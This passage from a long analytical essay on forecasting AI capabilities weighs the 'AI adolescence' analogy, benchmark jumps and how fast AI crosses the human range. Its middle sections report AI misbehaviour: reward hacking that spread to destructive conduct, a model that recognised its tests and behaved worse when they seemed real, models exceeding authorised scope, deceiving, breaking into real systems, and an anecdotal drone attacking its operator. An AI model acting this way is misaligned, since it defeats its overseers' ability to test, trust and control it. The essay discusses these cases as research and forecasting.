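| 6,500 to 8,500 | Forms the heads that record the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Forms induction heads and gets better at using earlier text |
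| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

These look more like Piaget's stages than anything else in this debate. Their order makes sense because the induction heads depend on the heads that record previous tokens, and runs with other random seeds gave similar divisions. But Hoogland and colleagues do not claim that other models develop in the same way, and they expect the changes to be more gradual in larger ones. Later stages aren't always better, either. In a second experiment, a tiny model that learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples kept improving on typical problems in its later stages but got worse on those with unusually large numbers.

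The researchers found the boundaries by looking back over the curve, so they didn't predict any of the transitions. But the heads that later performed induction began to work together during the second stage, before the model's output or attention patterns showed any sign of it, and someone who already knew what to look for could have noticed.

In another transition, called grokking, a model generalises long after it has memorised its training examples. Power and colleagues reported in 2022 that a small network could learn all its training examples in arithmetic, keep failing on new ones for a long time, and then quite suddenly get those right too. Ziyue Li and colleagues found a similar delay in a language model with seven billion weights. It occurred at different times for different kinds of material and was longer for harder material. They also found that as the model began to generalise,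 similar examples took increasingly similar routes through the network. The similarity of these routes had a correlation above 0.97 with the test results, while the training loss changed little.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports changes in several continuous measures at the same point in training, which is hard to attribute to one strict scoring rule, so some transitions are real. Researchers can sometimes also predict what affects their timing. Zucchet and colleagues used a simplified model to predict that repeating the relevant material would shorten the wait before attention focuses on the right token. When they tested this, repetition made learning two to four times faster. But they already knew which transition to look for, and someone forecasting a new model's abilities usually doesn't.

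### Do networks have a critical period?

In people, some kinds of learning depend on timing. A child whose cataracts are removed late may never see normally, and people who start a second language as adults rarely sound like native speakers. Psychologists call the time when such learning works best a critical period. If neural networks had critical periods too, something missing from early training might limit a model permanently.

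Alessandro Achille and colleagues found an effect like this in image recognition. They trained networks on blurred pictures, to roughly imitate cataracts, and later switched to sharp ones. When the blurred phase lasted too long, the networks never fully caught up. Training them first on upside-down pictures did much less lasting harm.

The result was different for language. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) trained models with the GPT-2 and RoBERTa designs on 600 million tokens each of two languages. Some models alternated between the two from the start, while others learned German or Finnish before beginning English. Starting English late did no harm, and the late starters often ended up slightly better than the models that had learned both languages together. Even when the researchers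 made the first phase eight times as long, the models could still learn English well.

The models also differed from people in how much they forgot. Adults who emigrate usually keep their first language, though children may lose it. Korean-born children adopted in France, some as old as eight, later showed no recognition of Korean. The models forgot nearly all of their first language once training on it stopped, however long that training had lasted, but kept it if the second phase of training still included it.

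Constantinescu and colleagues created a critical period in their models by adding a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most for the first language. The models then remembered more of that language and learned the second one less well, as people do. This is only weak evidence that human critical periods have a biological cause, because the models differ from brains in so many other ways.

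The two results may be compatible, because blurred pictures lack the fine detail a network needs to build its first visual features, whereas a model trained on German still learns much that is useful for English. Neither result suggests that a language model will stop learning because it has reached a certain age.

### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

The most dramatic recent rise in scores was on ARC-AGI-3, the third version of ARC Prize's test. Earlier versions used fixed puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes the new version as a set of small games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. Scores also depend on the number of actions taken, so a system that wins after many wasted actions scores lower than an efficient one. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says the designers wanted a test that would be easy for humans and hard for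 AI.

ARC Prize reports that people can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3, but AI models almost entirely failed them for about four months. The best model at the March release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, according to ARC Prize. Its July post "Claude Opus 5" reports a score of about 30% for that model. In September, according to its post "OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3", Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard test software and 99.9% with other software that included OpenAI's methods for managing the model's context.

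Astra's two results, 62.7% and 99.9%, came out on the same day, so about 37 points of the difference between 0.5% and 99.9% came from the software around the model. Similarly, a pupil allowed to take notes may do much better in an exam without having learned anything new. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, which leaves a rise of about 62 points in six months.

Even that rise may not be entirely due to better general ability. ARC Prize had released a preview in July 2025, so developers could have trained their models on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) warns that models can overfit to a carefully designed test once developers train for it directly. I can't tell from the scores alone how much such training contributed.

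Over the same months, the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at close to its usual rate. A rapid rise in one benchmark has little effect on such a broad index. ARC Prize, by contrast, picks tasks that current models fail, so its scores have to start near zero and any later success is likely to look sudden. Scores on the first version also stayed below 20% for five years before models solved nearly all of it.

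In March 2026, a forecaster who looked only at the 0.5% score would have had almost no way to predict 30% in July. The history of the first version of the test was a better guide because it suggested that scores on this kind of test can rise very quickly once they begin to rise, but a forecaster couldn't have used it to predict when that would happen.

### What a forecaster can extrapolate

Sudden changes in single skills can add up to a smooth trend. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) summarises a proposal by Michaud and colleagues that networks learn many separate skills, starting with those they need most often. Each skill arrives abruptly but at a different time, so the total error falls steadily. Similarly, parents of a two-year-old can predict roughly how many words the child will know by next summer much better than whether "giraffe"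 will be one of them.

Pre-training loss and broad indexes are the easiest to forecast. Single skills are harder, but researchers have found ways to get some warning of them. Hu and colleagues let a model attempt a task repeatedly until it succeeds, which reveals success rates far too low for an ordinary test to detect. Snell and colleagues train small models specifically on a task and use the results to predict when larger models will manage it without that training. According to Berti and colleagues, this second method works only up to about four times the scale already tested, which gives little more than a year's warning at the recent growth rate of training compute.

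The ten-step task shows how a forecast of this kind could work. Suppose a company finds that a model gets each step right 80% of the time, and that the error per step has been halving every year. If this continues, the error will fall from 20% to 10%, 5%, 2.5% and 1.25% over the next four years, and success on the whole task will rise from 11% to 35%, 60%, 78% and 88%. A year before the 80% measurement, success on the whole task would have been under 1%, so a company that tested only the whole task would have had almost nothing to extrapolate from.

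Real steps aren't independent. A model that misunderstands the first one will probably get the others wrong too, so the company should still test the whole task from time to time. The method also requires knowing the steps, which is fairly easy for processing an invoice, but nobody has a reliable list for working out the rules of an unfamiliar game.

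## Do capabilities come before judgement, as in human adolescence?

A forecaster may be able to predict when a model will manage a ten-step job without knowing whether it will stick to the job its user gave it. People who compare AI development to adolescence usually predict that capabilities will come before the judgement to use them. This is easy to believe because most people have seen it in teenagers, but those who make the comparison disagree about who the adolescent in it represents.

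### Whose adolescence?

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei compares humanity to an adolescent. He starts from a scene in the film *Contact*, in which a panel interviews an astronomer who hopes to represent humanity in a meeting with aliens. Asked what single question she would put to them, she replies, "how did you survive this technological adolescence without destroying yourself?" Amodei thinks AI is about to give humanity almost unimaginable power, and he doubts that our social, political and technological systems are mature enough for it. The adult in this comparison would be a civilisation that had dealt with the risks and used AI to improve everyone's life.

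Most commentators read Amodei this way. Kahn (2026) titled his article *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* compares humanity to a teenager who has just got the keys to a supercar, and Quartz sums up the danger as power growing faster than institutions.

Others apply the word to AI itself. You On AI Encyclopedia's *The Adolescence of Technology* explains Amodei's title as meaning that AI can already do real damage but isn't mature enough to make decisions unsupervised, so it needs structures like those that guide adolescents. The entry is a weak source for what Amodei meant, but the idea is common. The information scientist Chirag Shah has compared a future general AI to an average teenager, and Sutskever's eager fifteen-year-old is another version of it.

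The difference matters because the two readings cover different dangers. Amodei asks the reader to imagine 50 million geniuses appearing in one country around 2027, and lists five worries about them. They might have hostile goals of their own. If they follow orders, a terrorist could use them to kill people, or a dictator or a company could use them to seize power. Even if they are peaceful, they could put huge numbers of people out of work, or change the world so fast that it becomes unstable. Only the first worry is about the AI's judgement, since the other four would remain even if every model did exactly what people told it to.

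Amodei argues that someone who can make a biological weapon has probably spent years getting a PhD in molecular biology. That takes discipline and leaves the person with a career to lose, so very few people who could make such a weapon want to. He fears that AI will give this ability to terrorists who want a weapon but lack the discipline to learn how to make one. In his example, the years of training protect against misuse, and even a perfectly behaved model would remove that protection if it did whatever users asked.

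Forecasters should watch laws, companies and governments if humanity is the adolescent, because the dangerous period ends when these catch up with AI. If the adolescent is AI, they should watch how models behave and expect bad behaviour to become rarer as later models mature. Both comparisons could be true, and Amodei worries about both.

Amodei says powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, though it could also take considerably longer. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for weeks and can run as millions of copies. He favours starting with laws that require AI companies to disclose what they find out about their models, and Anthropic supported two such laws. California's SB 53 was already in force when his essay came out, but New York's RAISE Act, according to Mondaq, takes effect only on 1 January 2027, eleven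 months after the essay. If his shortest estimate is right, the New York law will take effect only shortly before powerful AI arrives.

### Reasoning at sixteen, self-control in the twenties

*The value of the dual systems model of adolescent risk-taking* (Strang, Chein and Steinberg, 2013) describes a well-known psychological explanation of why teenagers take risks, in which two brain systems develop on different timetables. One responds to rewards and emotions, and involves the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, and part of the prefrontal cortex. The other controls impulses, and depends mainly on outer parts of the prefrontal cortex and regions connected with them. Teenagers take more risks because the pull of rewards is already strong while the control system is still immature.

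Steinberg, Icenogle and colleagues (2018), in *Around the World, Adolescence Is a Time of Heightened Sensation Seeking*, measured sensation seeking (the appetite for new and exciting experiences) and self-regulation in more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in eleven countries. Sensation seeking rose from before adolescence to a peak at 19 and then declined, while self-regulation rose steadily and levelled off between 23 and 26. The pattern was largely the same across countries, though the size of the changes differed somewhat.

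Reasoning matures before self-control. *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context* cites an analysis of more than 900 people in which logical reasoning and memory reached adult levels by 16, while self-control and thinking about the future, especially among friends, didn't fully mature until the twenties. The article calls this a "maturity gap". This part of the research best fits the comparison with AI because it compares what people can work out with what they actually do, whereas the dual-systems account concerns the gap between the pull of a reward and the ability to resist it.

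The averages hide a lot of variation. *An Evaluation of Dual Systems Theories of Adolescent Delinquency* followed a general sample of young people and found that the theory could explain a teenage peak in offending for just over 7% of them, and for 10% of the boys. Most showed neither an imbalance between sensation seeking and self-control nor a rise in delinquency. A small group can produce a peak in the average. If 93 teenagers out of 100 commit one minor offence a year throughout, and the other seven go from one to fifteen, the average nearly doubles.

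*On Imbalance of Impulse Control and Sensation Seeking and Adolescent Risk* also looked at individual development and found three typical paths. None fully matched the pattern predicted by the dual-systems model or the closely related maturational imbalance model, though two gave partial support. The dual-systems model predicts that impulse control will overtake sensation seeking in early adulthood, while the maturational imbalance model predicts that it will only catch up.

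The ages from the eleven countries are good evidence about teenagers in general, but much weaker evidence that capabilities must grow faster than judgement in any developing mind. Most of the young people in the delinquency study didn't go through that imbalance.

### What would have to mature in a model?

People gain self-control between 16 and 25 partly because their brains keep developing, whatever their parents do. A model does not mature on its own. A badly behaved model stored for ten years would behave just as badly when someone ran it again. Its behaviour changes only when people train it further, give it different instructions, or limit what it can do.

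Amodei describes an experiment in which a small change in instructions made a large difference. Anthropic told its model Claude not to cheat, but trained it on tasks where it could get a high score by a trick instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking. After learning to cheat, Claude also behaved destructively in other ways. Amodei describes this as if Claude had concluded that it was a bad person. The developers then asked Claude to cheat whenever it could, because this would help them find the flaws in their training tasks. According to Amodei, that solved the problem, although only the instruction had changed and the model was no older or more capable.

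Reward hacking is the closest thing in a model to a teenager's appetite for rewards. Reinforcement learning makes whatever raised the score more likely to recur, including tricks, so the training that makes a model more capable can also make its conduct worse. Conduct is also hard to score automatically, because a program can't easily check whether the model went beyond what its user would have wanted. These are decent reasons to expect judgement to lag behind capability in models, but neither depends on a similarity to human development.

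A company can also finish a model and withhold it until it behaves well enough, whereas parents can't stop a teenager from growing stronger until he becomes sensible. The lag between capabilities and judgement that the public experiences therefore depends on how much effort the company puts into improving the model's behaviour, and on how long it is willing to wait while competitors release their own models.

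Waiting helps only if the company can tell when the model behaves well enough. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise some of its pre-release behaviour tests as tests. When researchers altered a test model's internal workings so that it treated the situation as real, it behaved worse. A teenager may similarly drive more carefully with an examiner in the car, but other people usually see them drive on ordinary days before lending them anything valuable.

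Amodei adds that faults could come to light late, because AI systems can do many more things, including hiding what they do, as they become more powerful than people. A fault that never mattered when a model was weak could then matter a great deal.

### Conduct in 2026

OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's conduct. Reuters reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, and that the findings also included deception. OpenAI had evidently thought the model capable enough to sell, so this is a fairly clear case of capability coming before acceptable conduct.

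Tests of its predecessor support the same conclusion. In September, The Next Web reported on simulations that the UK's AI Security Institute ran with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

Completing an attack takes ability as well as a tendency to try, so the newer model doesn't necessarily have worse judgement. The table uses invented figures for attempts and for success to show how the two combine.

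| Model | Attempts an attack | Succeeds when it tries | Completes an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 30% of runs | 21% | 6.3% of runs |
| Newer model, same conduct | 30% | 97% | 29.1% |
| Newer model, half as many attempts | 15% | 97% | 14.6% |

The first two rows come very close to the institute's results, even though both models attempt an attack equally often. In the last row, the newer model's conduct is twice as good as the older one's, yet it completes more than twice as many attacks. The danger can therefore grow while conduct improves, if capability improves faster. This is much more believable than the claim that models become rebellious as they grow up, and anyone with separate figures for attempts and successes could test it.

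Developers have often assessed other new models favourably. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, for example, it called the model the most robustly aligned it had released, meaning roughly that the model behaved as its developers intended. Claude models had also become much more capable that year, so at least by Anthropic's account, capability and conduct improved together.

In July 2026, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. This episode fits either reading of adolescence, because the models did something harmful and a mistake by the people in charge of the evaluations gave them the chance.

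Systems running side by side can also behave very differently. METR investigated the July attack on Hugging Face and found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined in. METR thought the agents' main aim was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, which is closer to reward hacking than to a teenager's search for excitement.

Models' conduct varied as their capability grew, with no steady improvement or decline. It's hard to be more precise, because companies assess their own models with different tests, and nobody has a measure of conduct comparable to METR's time horizon. The evidence supports the view that judgement can lag behind capability, but not the more comforting part of the comparison, that the trouble is a phase and will pass by itself. Developers brought about every improvement that Amodei describes.

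### Rules, negotiation, partnership

*Raising AI* (Shah, 2026) argues that AI developers can learn from parents. Shah thinks the AI safety debate has split into two camps, one that wants to contain AI with rules and restrictions and another that wants to distribute it widely so that many people can find its faults. He has argued for both and now thinks neither works. In his view, containment works on a small child who stays where you put them, but fails once the child can walk and wants things. Openness helps people catch errors, but doesn't give a system good values.

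Shah illustrates the problem with rules using a story about a military drone, which may have been a simulation or only a thought experiment. The drone had a target, but a human operator could veto the strike, so the drone attacked the operator. When the team deducted points for that, it attacked the tower the operator used to communicate. Shah says that with enough added rules, a system can no longer do the job it was built for.

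He thinks parents solve a similar problem by giving freedom in stages. In his first stage for AI, Conformity, the system follows strict rules while its abilities are narrow. In the second, Consultation, people explain and negotiate as its abilities broaden. The third, Collaboration, is a partnership that starts when the system has surpassed people in some areas. The book places these stages along the path from narrow to general AI and includes a nine-year plan for getting through them.

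In an earlier editorial, *Lessons from Parenting to Build Better AI*, Shah (2024) gave a simpler version of the comparison, in which people are authoritarian parents to narrow AI and general AI listens to them "like a good teenager". He also wrote that general AI would develop a form of consciousness. He now says that he isn't claiming AI is conscious or a child, and that he is borrowing the structure of the parent-child relationship. This position is more careful and avoids many of the objections to the grade scale.

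Shah's stages still have a problem, because they grant more freedom as capability grows. Parents lend a daughter the car because she has shown that she can be trusted with it, not merely because she has become stronger than they are. If judgement lags behind capability, AI systems would get the most freedom when the gap is widest. "Surpassed people in some areas" is also a loose test for systems with uneven abilities. A model that does research mathematics meets it even if the model can't reliably count jars on a shelf or stay within its instructions.

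Shah could answer that strict rules will fail as systems become more capable, so people should use the early stages to instil values. That seems right, but then the move to the next stage should depend on evidence that the systems have those values.

In his 2025 book, also called *Raising AI*, De Kai treats everyone as a parent of AI. He writes in *An Excerpt from Raising AI* that perhaps 800 billion AIs live among 8 billion humans. He says they came into our lives 10 to 20 years ago and are now "tweens" with enormous influence, and he asks readers how their parenting is going.

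A review, *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, objects that De Kai's framing puts responsibility in the wrong place. It argues that the engineers who train a model are its early parents and the companies that deploy it are its later parents. Users are more like the neighbourhood a child moves through, which influences the child but isn't responsible as a parent is. The reviewer thinks the framing is especially dangerous coming from someone who builds AI, because it lets a parent blame the environment for how the child turned out.

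The reviewer is mostly right, because a released model's weights don't change when someone is patient and polite with it. De Kai's argument applies better to systems that keep adjusting to what people click on, such as news feed algorithms.

### The lever and the machinery

Yudkowsky raised a deeper objection to such proposals in his 2008 essay *Detached Lever Fallacy*, now on Read the Sequences. The title comes from an old television story in which the hero pries a lever off an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. He takes it back to his own ship, which can then do the same. In reality the lever would be useless without the machinery it was connected to. Yudkowsky thinks a loving but occasionally strict upbringing is a lever of this kind. It works on a human baby because evolution has built machinery that responds to it.

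Yudkowsky's main example is an animal that grows a thicker coat in cold weather. This animal needs more complicated genes than one whose coat is always thick, because it must also sense the cold and respond by growing fur. Cold weather won't thicken the coat of a species without those genes. In the same way, he argues, a child's kindness in response to kindness is an inborn reaction that evolution shaped in human groups. Soviet educators tried to raise selfless citizens and failed, because no upbringing can bring out a reaction that people don't have. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would still have that goal after a happy childhood. Turing hoped that a child's brain was mostly blank sheets, but Yudkowsky calls the blank slate a chimera.

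In the essay, Yudkowsky asks whether programmers will really write, line by line, the code that makes an AI respond to its upbringing as a child does. That part is out of date, because nobody writes a modern model's behaviour line by line. But he thinks the objection also applies to neural networks, as he explains in *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, an online conversation with Scott Alexander. They discuss why most children whose parents punish them for stealing learn "don't steal", when "don't get caught stealing" would fit the punishments just as well.

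Alexander suggests that a child could learn not to steal without an inborn mechanism for it. A five-year-old is bad at stealing and gets caught even when he thinks he won't, so the simple rule "never steal" works better for him, and he never goes back to test it later. Yudkowsky replies that people have many inborn reactions to do with cheating. For example, they solve a logic puzzle more easily when it is about catching cheats than when it has the same form but uses only letters and numbers. He estimates that the genes that wire the brain amount to about 7.5 megabytes, selected over millions of years among other people who were trying to deceive and to detect deceivers. He doesn't expect training a large network by adjusting its weights to produce the same result, because the process is so different.

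Alexander suggests that children learn honesty because they get caught while they are still too clumsy to cheat well. If he is right, this is a problem for developers, because they do most of the work on a model's conduct after pre-training, when it already has a large part of its ability. The model may never go through a long period in which every attempt to cheat fails. A new model trained from random weights also hasn't been through the penalties its predecessor received for cheating.

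The best reply to Yudkowsky is that today's models do have some machinery for an upbringing to act on, because they learned from human writing. Amodei says pre-training gives a model many humanlike motivations, or "personas", and later training mostly selects among them. Anthropic tries to guide the selection with what it calls a constitution, a document that explains to Claude what character it should have and why. Amodei compares the document to a letter from a dead parent that a child opens on reaching adulthood, and the training to a child imitating good characters in books. The reward-hacking experiment fits this account. Asking for the same cheating as a favour would make no difference to a machine that only wanted paperclips, but it changed how the model behaved, just as it would change how a person felt about the cheating.

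This answers part of the objection. Human writing also contains murderers, fanatics and many stories about robots that turn on their makers, and Amodei worries that models could learn to behave like them. An inherited persona may also work differently underneath from a human disposition, and fail in situations that the writing doesn't cover. Yudkowsky told Alexander that several things go wrong at once, and that it wouldn't be enough for one or even three of them to go as they do in ordinary children. Amodei rejects the idea that disaster is likely by default, but he also wants researchers to look inside the models, because he can't be sure that the character training has worked. Raising a model on good examples has some effect, but neither Yudkowsky nor Amodei would rely on it alone.

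### A nine-year plan for models that last months

A nine-year plan for raising AI that began when OpenAI released GPT-2 in February 2019 would still have more than a year to run, but GPT-2 is now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra in thirteen months. If Amodei's shortest estimate is right, AI will surpass people in nearly everything during the first quarter of Shah's plan.

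The deeper difficulty is that developers replace models, while a child who earns trust at twelve is the same person at fifteen. Developers can reuse the training data, the methods, the tests and a document such as Claude's constitution, but the old model's good record doesn't automatically apply to the new one, so it isn't enough to justify giving the new model the same permissions.

A plan measured in years makes more sense for people. Legislators need years to pass and revise laws, and companies need time to learn which tasks they can safely hand over to AI. If humanity is the adolescent, its adolescence could reasonably last nine years, although humanity may gain the power well before it ends.

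A developer could base each model's permissions on evidence about that model, for example by letting it edit files without approval after a certain number of clean test runs and spend money after more. If a model completes 3,000 varied runs without exceeding its permissions, the developer can be about 95% confident that it exceeds them in fewer than one in a thousand runs of that kind. Copies of the model could finish those runs in a day, whereas a teenager who drives twice a day would need about four years to make 3,000 trips.

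The calculation is valid only if the model behaves in the tests as it does elsewhere, which Anthropic's experience with Sonnet 4.5 puts in doubt. It also doesn't cover situations that the tests left out. A developer can add test runs quickly, but some of those situations come up only when the model is doing real work for people, so finding them takes as long as that work does.

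## Does AI progress level off at the adult human level?

People stop gaining ability rapidly in early adulthood, so someone who extends the comparison to AI will expect progress to level off near the ability of a capable adult, or at least to pause there for some years. If so, a company's AI colleagues could be about as capable in ten years as when it took them on.

### How wide is the human range?

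Yudkowsky argued against this assumption in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, on Read the Sequences. He writes that people picture intelligence as a line from the "village idiot" to Einstein because in everyday life they only deal with other people. He draws a longer line, with the mouse and the chimpanzee on the left, the village idiot and Einstein close together a little further right, and a long stretch beyond them. He places the two men close together because their brains have the same parts and differ only in minor adjustments, whereas a chimpanzee's brain differs far more from both.

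In a 2015 talk, transcribed by Amara as *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used this picture to forecast that AI progress won't stop at the human level ("The train doesn't stop at Humanville Station"). He expects AI to take many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach that of a chimpanzee, and still more to reach that of a "village idiot", but only a few moments after that to pass the physicist Ed Witten.

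In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI is likely to develop, says she thinks the argument from similar brains is a mistake. She imagines a yard of rocket cars that look alike, some of which barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. A mechanic could fix one of those in an afternoon, but someone whose home-made car has just matched its speed is still far from having a working rocket car. Similarly, a less able person's brain may be a good design with some damage. Harmful mutations arise in every generation, so people would differ in ability no matter how hard it was to design a better brain.

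Grace's argument removes one reason to expect AI to cross the human range quickly, but it doesn't show that the crossing will be slow. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* adds some evidence that the range is wide when measured by performance. In one year of the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, a third of entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. But it's unclear how much of such a difference comes from general ability and how much from practice.

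tickybob (2025), in *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?*, tries to express the width in orders of magnitude of training compute. The number of neurons in the cortex varies between people, with a standard deviation of up to 17%. Brain volume, which roughly tracks that number, explains perhaps 5% of the variation in intelligence test scores. If neurons had to explain all of it, their standard deviation would have to be larger by a factor of 1/√0.05:

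17% × 4.47 ≈ 76%

The most able of ten billion people should be about 6.5 standard deviations above the average, which corresponds to about six times as many neurons as the average person (1 + 0.76 × 6.5). A language model with six times as many weights also needs about six times as much data, so training it takes about 36 times as much compute. If training compute keeps growing 3.6-fold a year, the rate Alexander reports, developers would reach that 36-fold increase in under three years.

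tickybob calls this a toy model, and it has at least two serious weaknesses. Nobody has shown that brains improve with size as language models do. The calculation also assumes that ability follows a bell curve, but test publishers rescale raw scores to produce that curve, so the scores can't confirm it.

AI also fits poorly on a single line. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the inventor Ray Kurzweil's description of "narrow AI", which does one job at least as well as people. The usual line still places it below people because they can do so many other things. Language models are much broader, but their abilities are uneven, so there is no single moment when they reach the human level. GPT-4 scored near the top of many exams in March 2023, yet no model met Epoch's standard for an employee in its trial in late 2026, a gap of more than three years rather than Bostrom's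 few moments.

### How long machines took

AI Impacts has also estimated how long machines took to go from beginner to top human level at particular tasks. The durations below are calculated from the dates in its studies.

| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 years |
| English draughts (checkers) | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 years |
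| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 years |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018, strong professional | about 20 years |
| Finding diabetic eye disease in photographs | 1996, already just below specialists | 2016 | about 20 years |
| Naming objects in ImageNet photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |

Some of these dates are much better supported than others. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes its 1957 rating from a diagram that gives no sources. It dates the end of the crossing to 2006 because the program Rybka then had a higher rating than the best human, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov nine years earlier, but winning one match doesn't prove that a player is stronger overall.

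AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* uses a program that Arthur Samuel demonstrated on television in 1956 and a 1994 match in which the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion before he withdrew because of illness. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) uses only informed guesses about the early programs, because those programs didn't play in tournaments.

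Johnson's estimate of about ten years, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, is too low. The first program dates from 1996, and Google's program matched eight eye specialists twenty years later, in late 2016. Those twenty years covered only a small part of the human range, because the first program was already nearly as good as a specialist.

Machines therefore took decades to cross the human range in most of these tasks. Bostrom could reply that he was talking about general intelligence, while each of these programs did only one thing. AI Impacts accepts that general intelligence may behave differently, and that past durations are less useful for prediction if AI starts improving itself.

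### Why the durations differ

The human range is much wider in some tasks than others. In chess, it runs from somebody who has just learned the rules to a champion who has studied since childhood, but hardly anyone practises sorting ImageNet photographs. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) based its beginner level on five people, who were allowed five guesses per picture and got the right answer 74% to 89% of the time. Its expert level came from one trained annotator, who was right about 95% of the time. If millions of people had trained for ImageNet as they do for chess, the best would probably have scored higher, and machines might have needed longer to catch up.

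The time AI takes to cross the human range also depends on how much effort people put in. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, thinks that as soon as the game came out in 1998, hobbyists could write a program that beat a new player. DeepMind announced its StarCraft project in November 2016, according to AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, and its program AlphaStar was beating professionals in December 2018. Most of those twenty years passed before a large company made a serious attempt.

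Hardware was also much scarcer when people began writing chess programs. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* estimates that faster computers account for 30% to 50% of the recent gains in chess ratings, and better programs for the rest. If computing power doubled every two years, it grew by a factor of about 20 million in the 49 years that chess took. At the recent growth rate of training compute, the same increase would take about 13 years. Applying the 49-year chess timeline to today's models therefore assumes that money and hardware will grow as slowly as they did for chess.

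The choice of tasks also biases the durations, though the direction is unclear. Most of the well-documented cases are games, because games have clear winners and rated human players. Machines crossed the human range in arithmetic so quickly that nobody recorded the stages. For some other tasks, according to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, researchers compared programs only with experts, so there is no date for when programs reached beginner level. Leaving out such tasks can make crossings look slower than they usually are. But the table also leaves out everything machines still do badly, such as handling unfamiliar objects, and those crossings may be the longest.

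### Competition mathematics

Language models have crossed much of the human range in mathematics far faster than programs did in chess. Their scores on the MATH benchmark rose from about 5% in 2021 to above 90%, the score of an olympiad gold medallist, by 2024. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, is much harder than MATH. Entrants have to write full proofs for six problems worth seven points each.

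| Year | System | Score out of 42 | Who marked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | mathematicians using the olympiad's rules |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think | 35 | the olympiad's official markers |
| 2025 | an OpenAI model | 35 | former medallists, for OpenAI |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia and RedNote's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | the olympiad's official markers |
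| 2026 | models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI | 42 | AI agents, in an investor's test |

Google's systems took two to three days to achieve their 2024 maths Olympiad result, according to HotNews.ro's *Două modele AI au obținut 100% la cel mai prestigios concurs* (2026). Students get nine hours in total, so the comparison with them is imperfect. The AI systems that earned gold-medal scores the following year left one problem unsolved. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that the first model with a perfect score was the lightest in its family.

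Only the Huawei and RedNote scores in 2026 came from the official process, according to Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026). Agents built on Claude marked the other four models' answers. An automatic marker can miss a subtle gap in a proof, so those four results are weaker evidence.

In five years, AI went from failing most high-school competition problems to a perfect score at the olympiad. It didn't outscore every human there, because seven of the 666 students also got 42, the maximum score, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026). A plot of AI's olympiad scores over the next five years will therefore be flat at the level of the best teenagers, whatever happens to AI's mathematical ability.

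The same newspaper mentions a study in which every model tested scored below 10% on 25 unpublished research problems. In July, that result suggested that progress might level off between contest problems and research. Two months later, Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which makes a long plateau there seem unlikely. However, the two groups of problems are different, and solving a given problem is only part of research.

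### After machines passed the best humans

Chess is the best place to look for a pause at the human level, because ratings have no upper limit and people kept rating programs after they passed the best humans. From 1957 to 2006, the best program's rating rose from about 800 to 2902, or 43 points a year. By July 2020 it was 3558, a rise of 47 points a year since 2006. The early ratings are too uncertain to make the difference between 43 and 47 meaningful, but programs do not appear to have slowed down after passing the world champion.

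Human chess players do follow the pattern suggested by the comparison with childhood, improving quickly when young and leveling off as adults. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* compares chess programs with Magnus Carlsen, who rose to the top between the ages of 13 and 21. The programs started at a rating of 1631 in 1984 and took about twenty years to overtake people, so Carlsen improved much faster. But his rating peaked at 2882, the highest human rating on record as of 2020, when he was 23, while the programs kept improving.

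The rating formula gives an idea of how far ahead the programs got. If a player is D points behind an opponent, their expected share of the points is:

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Under the Elo formula, a human chess player rated 2882 would be expected to score about two points in a hundred games against a program rated 3558. The real figure could differ, since programs earn their ratings mostly by playing other programs.

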